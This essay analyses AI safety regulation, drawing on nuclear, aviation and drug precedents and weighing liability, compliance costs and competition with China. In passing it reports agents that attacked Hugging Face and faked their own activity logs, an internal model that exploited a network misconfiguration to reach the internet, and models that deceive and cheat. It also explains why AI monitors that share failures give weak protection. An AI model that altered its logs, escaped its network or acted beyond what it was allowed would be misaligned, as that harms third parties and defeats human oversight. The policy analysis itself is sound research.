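*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The works on domestic safety rules are mostly optimistic. Several recommend a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise to monitor a system from development through to use. Others suggest agreeing in advance which events a company must report, or making the operator carry liability and insurance, as nuclear law does. Some of this optimism comes from Hatz's selection, which excluded works that made no recommendations for AI. Hatz herself is more cautious, arguing that a precedent that does not fit can still be useful because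 it can show what will not work.

The older systems depend on several conditions. Whether AI meets them depends heavily on the kind of AI.

| Condition | Narrow AI, such as a stroke detector | Frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The design stays the same long enough to study | Often, if the maker plans its updates | Rarely; developers add tools and replace models within months |
| People can count the failures | Yes, if doctors later learn the right answer | Everyday errors, yes; catastrophes, no |
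| Engineers understand the causes | Partly, and the task has clear limits | Seldom |
| An independent body investigates accidents | Sometimes, through existing regulators | No permanent body exists |
| Someone can withdraw the product | Yes | Yes on the developer's servers; no once people have downloaded the weights |

Narrow systems can fit the existing rules fairly well. Researchers can prove mathematically that a small enough neural network, such as a 300-neuron version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, never makes certain errors. Levy and Perl put the practical limit of such proofs at a few thousand neurons. A hiring tool fits less well, because its mistakes are harder to recognise.

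Frontier models fail several of the conditions. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine pass-or-fail tests with estimates of probability, as every industry they studied does. But a pass-or-fail test needs a list of accidents to test against, and nobody can write a complete one for a system that people use for almost anything and that may gain abilities its developer did not expect. An AI model, unlike a reactor, may also look for ways around its safety rules.

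After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a demanding pass-or-fail certification programme. It certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as a measurement or a test of the hull, and does not accept estimates of probability. No frontier model could pass an equivalent test of its behaviour today, but a regulator could still apply pass-or-fail rules to the systems people design around the model. For example, an inspector can check whether a test environment has any physical connection to the internet, or whether a shutdown command stops every copy of the model within a minute.

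Aviation's method of multiplying small probabilities is also hard to apply to AI, because it assumes that failures are independent. A developer may use one AI model to monitor another. If each misses a dangerous action one time in 1,000, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss it. But two copies of the same model, or two models trained on similar data, may make the same mistake on the same input. In the worst case, the second model catches nothing the first misses, and the true figure is still one in 1,000. A developer that wants credit for a second safeguard should have to show that the two fail on different inputs.

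Accident investigation is much easier to copy because it does not require a stable design or a complete theory of how models work. After a crash, investigators recover recorders that the crew cannot rewrite. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs, and the outside investigators could examine only the period OpenAI allowed. A law could require logs that a model cannot alter and give a permanent investigative body the right to read them. Company lawyers would worry that the findings might be used in lawsuits. In aviation, US law bars the use of the safety board's conclusions on the cause of a crash as evidence in a claim for damages.

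AI also has some advantages. A developer can run a million tests overnight, record everything a model does on its servers and correct every hosted copy within hours, while Boeing had to modify its aircraft one at a time. But each correction makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors periodically examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, while software continuously monitors what changes quickly, with an extra review after each major release or serious incident.

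### Rules that came after the deaths

Most of these protections followed a disaster:

| Disaster | Response |
| --- | --- |
| 1937: a poisonous medicine kills more than 100 Americans | 1938: companies must submit evidence of safety before sale |
| 1956: two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 | 1958: Congress creates the FAA |
| About 1960: thalidomide harms more than 10,000 babies | 1962: drugs need positive approval and proof that they work |
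| 1988: Piper Alpha burns, killing 167 | 1992: platforms need an accepted safety case |
| 2018–19: two 737 MAX airliners crash, killing 346 | 2020: Congress reforms aircraft certification |

Nuclear power is the main exception. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before any commercial plant had opened in the United States, because lawmakers had already seen the destruction at Hiroshima. Thalidomide is a partial exception, because the 1938 law, though weak, gave Kelsey the authority to keep asking questions, and thousands of American families escaped a disaster that struck other countries. Rules written in advance can therefore work even when legislators do not know exactly what they are guarding against.

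Eguiluz and colleagues describe the difficulty of timing regulation as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, people can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, the technology is so widespread that change is slow and expensive. The older industries mostly accepted slow and expensive change. They let accidents happen, learned from them and tightened the rules.

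Correcting rules after harm occurs is acceptable for most AI risks. If a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the harm can be serious, but society survives and regulators can fix the rule. This approach does not work for an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, because there might be no chance to apply the lesson. For those few dangers, regulators have to learn from near misses, experiments and disasters in other fields, and act before the evidence is conclusive. Some of the resulting rules will turn out to have been unnecessary, which is a reason to confine them to irreversible harms and review them often.

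### The case against the comparison

Sceptics can point out that today's aviation rules developed over a century of flying. If a regulator in 1910 had demanded fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, nobody would have flown, and engineers would never have learned how to build a safe airliner. On this view, frontier AI is at a similarly early stage, and strict rules would halt its development before anyone understands it.

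They can also argue that AI belongs in a different category. The critics Hatz cites call it a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. It develops quickly, many private developers build it, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Electricity and computing, which governments regulate mostly by use, may be closer comparisons than reactors.

A good safety record also doesn't prove that the rules produced it. Aircraft would have become safer without the FAA, if only because airlines lose money when planes crash. Strict nuclear rules may even have caused more deaths than they prevented, if they led utilities to burn coal instead. For the same amount of electricity, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima.

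These are good reasons not to copy the numerical targets or require something like aircraft certification for frontier models, but much weaker reasons to reject the institutions. An independent investigator, compulsory reports of near misses and a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth would all have been useful in 1910, and none would have stopped aeroplanes from flying. The coal example also applies to AI only where delay would do similar harm. Delaying a model that could speed up medical research may lead to deaths, but delaying a slightly better chatbot probably would not.

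The comparison with 1910 also depends on failures being small. An early aeroplane crash could kill the pilot and perhaps a few people on the ground, and the next designer could study the wreckage. A frontier model may be running as thousands of copies in many countries within days of its release, so its first serious failure could do far more harm than an early aeroplane crash.

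## The case for legal safety duties and the case against

Someone could accept every lesson from aviation and nuclear power and still deny that AI safety should be a legal duty. The case for a duty depends on four premises:

1. AI can severely harm people who never agreed to use it.
2. Developers left alone will do too little to prevent that harm.
3. Regulators can write duties that reduce the harm, and can check whether companies fulfil them.
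4. The reduction is worth more than it costs.

All four have to hold for the same duty. They may hold for a rule on biased hiring tools and fail for a cap on AI research, so a person can consistently support the rule and oppose the cap.

### Can AI severely harm outsiders?

AI already harms third parties. A rejected job applicant has no contract with the vendor of the hiring tool, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test. People disagree about how severe such harm could become.

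The best-known sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because engineers must turn new methods into products and organisations must then change how they work. They call catastrophic loss of control by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and warn that drastic rules to prevent it would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

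The economy of 2026 fits Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they answer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agrees on this point, citing average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. But they accept that an attacker does not have to wait for a company to reorganise. On misuse, they argue instead that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and they came to be used mainly for defence. The early internet was less secure, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites until defences improved.

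Critics dispute the forecast about control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) takes up a distinction from the original essay: astronomers can track an asteroid until they know whether it will hit the Earth, but no measurement can remove the risk of nuclear war, which depends on what people do. The reply puts AI closer to nuclear war. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor concerns recursive self-improvement, which it expects within two to ten years. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind.

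The evidence is incomplete, and much of it comes from METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that behave as badly as OpenAI's but are more capable could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has inside knowledge and a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot check his forecast.

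Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered, and this makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation. The attack did little damage, so it does not show that a catastrophe is near. It still seems enough to justify precautions, though perhaps not expensive ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose all legal duties. They count transparency and auditing requirements among the areas where both camps agree, and a legal scholar writing in Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. They object to "extraordinary" interventions, which they identify by three features. Applied to measures from earlier sections, their test gives very different results:

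| Measure | Acts before anyone has shown harm? | Restricts companies for what others might do? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a safety plan (SB 53) | Yes | Barely | No |
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The federal suspension of an Anthropic model in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By this standard, an administration that says it opposes regulation has taken the most extraordinary step of the three.

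### Would developers take enough care anyway?

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and halves a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth $50 million to society. But if the developer would lose only $2 billion in such an accident, mainly through lost customers, the safeguard is worth $10 million to the developer, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

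Those who trust the market reply that a developer would lose far more than that. *Radical Optionality* grants that frontier companies have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputation and bring in regulators, but argues that relying on the market alone has serious limits. Reputation works best when customers can judge what they are buying. Dave and colleagues describe AI as a "credence good", one whose quality buyers cannot directly assess, and say that buyers therefore rely on test scores. Buyers may never learn how well a developer guards its model's weights, even if they can tell within a day whether the model writes good code.

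Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes an argument he calls the "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. The same can happen with customers and the press.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. It also reports, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, that in October 2026 it completed a non-binding goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that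 its safety measures could catch up.

Companies have also weakened promises that became burdensome. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause, blaming the lack of effective regulation as well as competition, according to Firstpost. It had issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company, under some conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

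Williams and Freund explain that the old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards but moves protection against theft by foreign governments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth anything.

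That last conclusion goes too far. Companies have tended to keep the safeguards they could maintain on their own and to loosen those that would have put them behind competitors. The pause in November is the best counterexample, but Anthropic can end it at any time, and pausing was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for a struggling company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing down, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

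Even if every developer wanted to slow down, they might need a law to do it. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. This is a stronger reason for legal duties than the claim that developers are careless, because it applies even if they all take safety seriously.

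### Lawsuits instead of rules

Some people who accept the first two premises still prefer liability to regulation. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether lawsuits or regulation will control a danger better.

| Condition | Lawsuits work well when | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The company understands the risk better than a regulator | Mostly true, though on catastrophes the company is guessing too |
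| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | True for one hospital's repairs; false for a pandemic |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can trace the harm and will sue | Often false; the attacker may vanish, and the developer holds the logs |
| Administrative cost | Occasional court cases cost less than constant supervision | True if harm is rare, but supervising a handful of developers is also cheap |

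The biggest problem with relying on liability for frontier AI is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November 2026, according to Salvaggio, and its shares would be worth much less if it had helped to cause a pandemic. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, the threat of a larger award doesn't deter it any further.

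Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, which seems right for AI. Lawsuits work well for harms from hiring tools, faulty medical advice and moderate cyberattacks if victims can get the evidence, but they work poorly for the worst disasters.

To address this weakness, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat building advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful. If a model caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

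As an illustration, suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $5 million of damage and a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe:

- **Ordinary damages:** the developer expects to pay 1/100 × $5 million = $50,000.
- **The uncompensated risk:** society expects to lose 1/1,000,000 × $10 trillion = $10 million.
- **Punitive damages needed:** the court would collect them only in the 1 in 100 case, so it must charge $10 million ÷ 1/100 = $1 billion.

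With that charge, the developer bears the whole expected cost and has a reason to prevent the catastrophe, which no court could punish afterwards.

The proposal is clever but hard to carry out. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The proposed award is 200 times the compensation. It also depends entirely on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check. If that chance were one in 100,000, the right award would be $10 billion. Some dangers may also cause no smaller harm beforehand for which anyone could sue.

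Insurers might estimate the risks more carefully than a jury, and could demand safeguards before they sell a policy. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that insurers can price such risks with so little historical data. He also asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it. Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents would help with both problems, so anyone who prefers to rely on lawsuits has a reason to support at least those duties.

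### Can regulators write duties that work?

*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Engineers cannot yet do this reliably for powerful models, and passing a statute will not give them a method. If a law required a model to be aligned, nobody could verify that it was.

Legislators can require precautions even when a model's goals are uncertain. Lorica recounts that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its defences. An inspector can check a network without understanding the model's goals. Lorica doubts broader restrictions but supports concrete security requirements, monitoring for unauthorised activity and reports of serious incidents involving internal models.

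A law could also give safety researchers more time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger, because current models deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. This depends on companies using the time for safety research, which a law that only slowed development would not guarantee.

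Neel Guha and colleagues made a broader case for caution in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They examined proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found two recurring faults. Some proposals do not match the harm they are meant to prevent. An AI registry, for example, does little about fraud when nobody enforces the consumer law that already forbids it. Other proposals pursue conflicting goals. A vendor needs data on applicants' race to test a hiring tool for racial bias, but privacy rules discourage collecting it. They also asked which agency would coordinate the work, how it would stop the scope of the rules from growing, and what measurements it would use when specialists had not agreed on any.

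These criticisms are a stronger argument against vague laws that promise to make AI safe, fair, private and accurate all at once than against having any law. Without a law, these goals would still conflict, and developers would resolve the conflicts in private. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, later helped to write the Carnegie report on implementing California's law, so at least one of these critics thinks workable regulation is possible.

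A simulation by Dave and colleagues suggests that a sensible safety measure can backfire. Its regulators, like real ones, cannot see a model's true abilities and must act on test scores, incident reports and news coverage. Keeping the test questions secret made scores a better guide to users' satisfaction on most tests but a worse one on a few. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, so it does not show that secret tests would fail in practice, but it is a reason to try a rule on a small scale before writing it into a statute.

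The evidence dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe remains, but acting too early is often easier to correct than acting too late, because a legislature can repeal an unnecessary reporting duty within a year but can't undo a pandemic. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accept that nobody knows how far automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. They still want some preparation now.

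Duties that produce evidence are therefore the easiest to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, so both their theory and Amodei's support such duties. Gathering evidence could become an excuse for never acting on it, but a legislature could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what finding would trigger a stricter rule.

### What the duties cost

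Most of the cost figures are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the proposed AI Act's high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. A supporting study estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm that had none. Both estimates predate the Act's final text. California's SB 53 probably adds little cost for developers that had already published safety frameworks.

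Suppose each of eight frontier developers spends $25 million a year on compliance, or $200 million in total. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the duties pay for themselves if they lower its yearly probability by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. That seems a modest requirement, but nobody can measure a change that small, and the same arithmetic would justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster were large enough.

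Measures that delay useful AI do much more harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent only 1 per cent of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by 0.06 percentage points. Whether a delay would save lives overall therefore depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and both figures are guesses.

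Eguiluz and colleagues argue that regulation and innovation are compatible because clear rules give companies legal certainty and earn customers' trust. They also point to *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a developer tests a product under official supervision before selling it. Their argument is plausible where a hospital will not buy an untested diagnostic tool, but less so where the law forbids a research laboratory to run an experiment.

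Kapoor and Narayanan propose spending the money instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks wherever they come from. Laboratories that make DNA to order would screen their customers better, and hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding their weaknesses. This would also protect people from foreign and open-weight models, which no American licence can do. They argue that trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would delay their spread by only a few months, because open-weight models are about that far behind the best closed ones.

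They are right that governments have neglected resilience. But hospitals cannot repair thousands of systems overnight, so a few months may matter a great deal, and they agree that restricting access might help in the short run. Better hospital security also does little if a developer loses control of a model inside its own network. Resilience spares AI companies the expense, but taxpayers and the hospitals would most likely pay instead.

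### Would rules entrench the largest companies?

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance costs $25 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent for a developer with $50 billion in sales and 5 per cent for one with $500 million.

Europe's general data protection law, the GDPR, shows that the effect can be real. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but a halving of new apps is still a large loss. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after enforcement began. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, because websites tended to drop the smaller ones.

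The GDPR covers firms of all sizes, while the main duties in the state frontier laws apply only to firms with revenue above $500 million, which gives start-ups below that threshold a small advantage. The European evidence is therefore more relevant to the AI Act's rules for hiring tools, which apply to vendors of every size, than to SB 53.

Companies can also capture a regulator by helping to write its rules. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Of the nine frameworks CSIS compared, only Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law left out security measures. In October 2026, Mowshowitz criticised a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, judging it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). James O'Sullivan describes a related worry in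 *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe.

A company's support for a law is little evidence for or against it, since a sincere developer and a calculating one might back the same bill. It is more useful to ask whether the law would require the company to do anything new, and whether it would stop others from setting stricter rules.

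### The race with China

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". Supporters of this view fear that safety duties would slow American developers and leave an authoritarian government with the strongest AI. Amodei shares part of that fear and cites it as a reason not to halt development, though he still wants to slow it.

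How much a safety duty helps China depends on how long it delays American developers. If they are six months ahead, publishing a safety plan would barely reduce their lead. A 30-day government review could delay each release by a month, unless the company did other testing on the model during those days. A one-year pause by American companies alone would more than erase the lead. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long unilateral pause but a weak one against SB 53.

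Some safety duties protect the American lead in AI. A duty to guard model weights serves both safety and competition, because a Chinese agency that stole the weights of the best American model would immediately gain the results of years of American work. China's government also has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be pointless if the two governments had no shared interest in safety.

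### Rules that outlive their purpose

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an exceptional response to AI could permanently expand government power, because AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses. They point to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software almost as a weapon. It restricted exports, proposed that the authorities always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

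The obvious remedy is an expiry date. Legislators would have to renew a rule every few years, and anyone who wanted to keep it would have to make the case for it. But useful rules can lapse too. In July 2023 the US programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks expired because Congress failed to renew it. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency powers and research caps, which officials could abuse and which may soon become pointless. Reporting duties take little work to meet and should stay in force until legislators repeal them.

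### Do weak duties protect a dangerous race?

Some critics think laws like SB 53 do too little and also do harm by giving false reassurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that anyone who builds superintelligent AI with present methods will cause human extinction, and they called for an international halt. If they are right about the danger, a safety framework sets out procedures for work that nobody should do. Requiring one by law leads the public to believe the danger is under control and lets politicians say they have dealt with it.

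The American record partly answers this. California's modest law, SB 53, led to similar ones in New York and Illinois, and legislators there introduced much stronger bills in December 2026. Public anger over the Hugging Face attack probably did more to prompt those bills than SB 53 did, but the law gave legislators something specific to criticise when it failed to cover the attack. Nobody can know whether California would have acted sooner without the law.

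A weak law does the most damage when it blocks a stronger one, which it can do by overriding state law or by protecting compliant companies from lawsuits. People who worry that weak laws give false reassurance have good reason to oppose such clauses, but a law can require companies to publish safety plans without including either kind.

### Do future catastrophes crowd out present harms?

Other critics say legislators are worrying about the wrong dangers. Sinha writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" the policy debate in September 2026, and that this has happened at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again*, considers climate change, extreme inequality and threats to elections more urgent than a sudden leap in AI. She also thinks "AI" is not a good name for these problems.

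AI already causes harm, so the case for acting on that harm doesn't depend on forecasts. Eguiluz and colleagues list a fake recording of a candidate that spread during Slovakia's 2023 election, AI-generated sexual images of children, and official systems that treated poor people unfairly.

It is less clear that concern about catastrophe takes attention from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Attention could still be diverted within government, because legislatures have limited time and agencies have limited staff. In the EU, duties for frontier models became enforceable in August 2026, while the Omnibus postponed those for hiring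 tools to December 2027. The official reason for the delay was late standards, so it does not prove that work on frontier models diverted attention from hiring tools.

Some duties are useful whether the problem is a biased hiring tool or an escaped AI agent. They include duties to give regulators test records on demand, let investigators read logs, and protect employees who report a lie.

### Facts and values

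A briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), observes that beliefs about where AI is heading shape which risks policymakers put first, often without anyone stating them. Two people may seem to disagree about liberty when they really disagree about a forecast. Sorting the main disputes by what could settle them makes this easier to see:

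| Dispute | Kind | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI soon improve itself much faster? | Fact | Measurements of progress that outsiders can check |
| Do developers keep expensive promises when rivals do not? | Fact | How long pauses like Anthropic's last |
| Do frontier laws keep new companies out? | Fact | The number of firms that enter the market or stay just below the thresholds |
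| How much present benefit should people give up to reduce a small chance of disaster? | Value | A political choice |
| Should AI companies or the public pay for protection? | Value | A political choice |
| Who may decide how fast AI develops? | Value | A political choice |

Legislators who agree on the facts and the arithmetic could still vote differently. Suppose two of them accept that a one-year delay would cause 600,000 deaths and would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the delay would save a net 400,000 lives. One legislator votes for it on that basis, while the other votes against it because the deaths from delay are nearly certain and the catastrophe would probably never have happened anyway.

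Governments could make disagreements over legal safety duties easier to resolve by publishing the probability estimates behind each proposed rule, along with the range of expert opinion. Opponents would then have to say whether they think the estimates are wrong or the trade-off is unacceptable.
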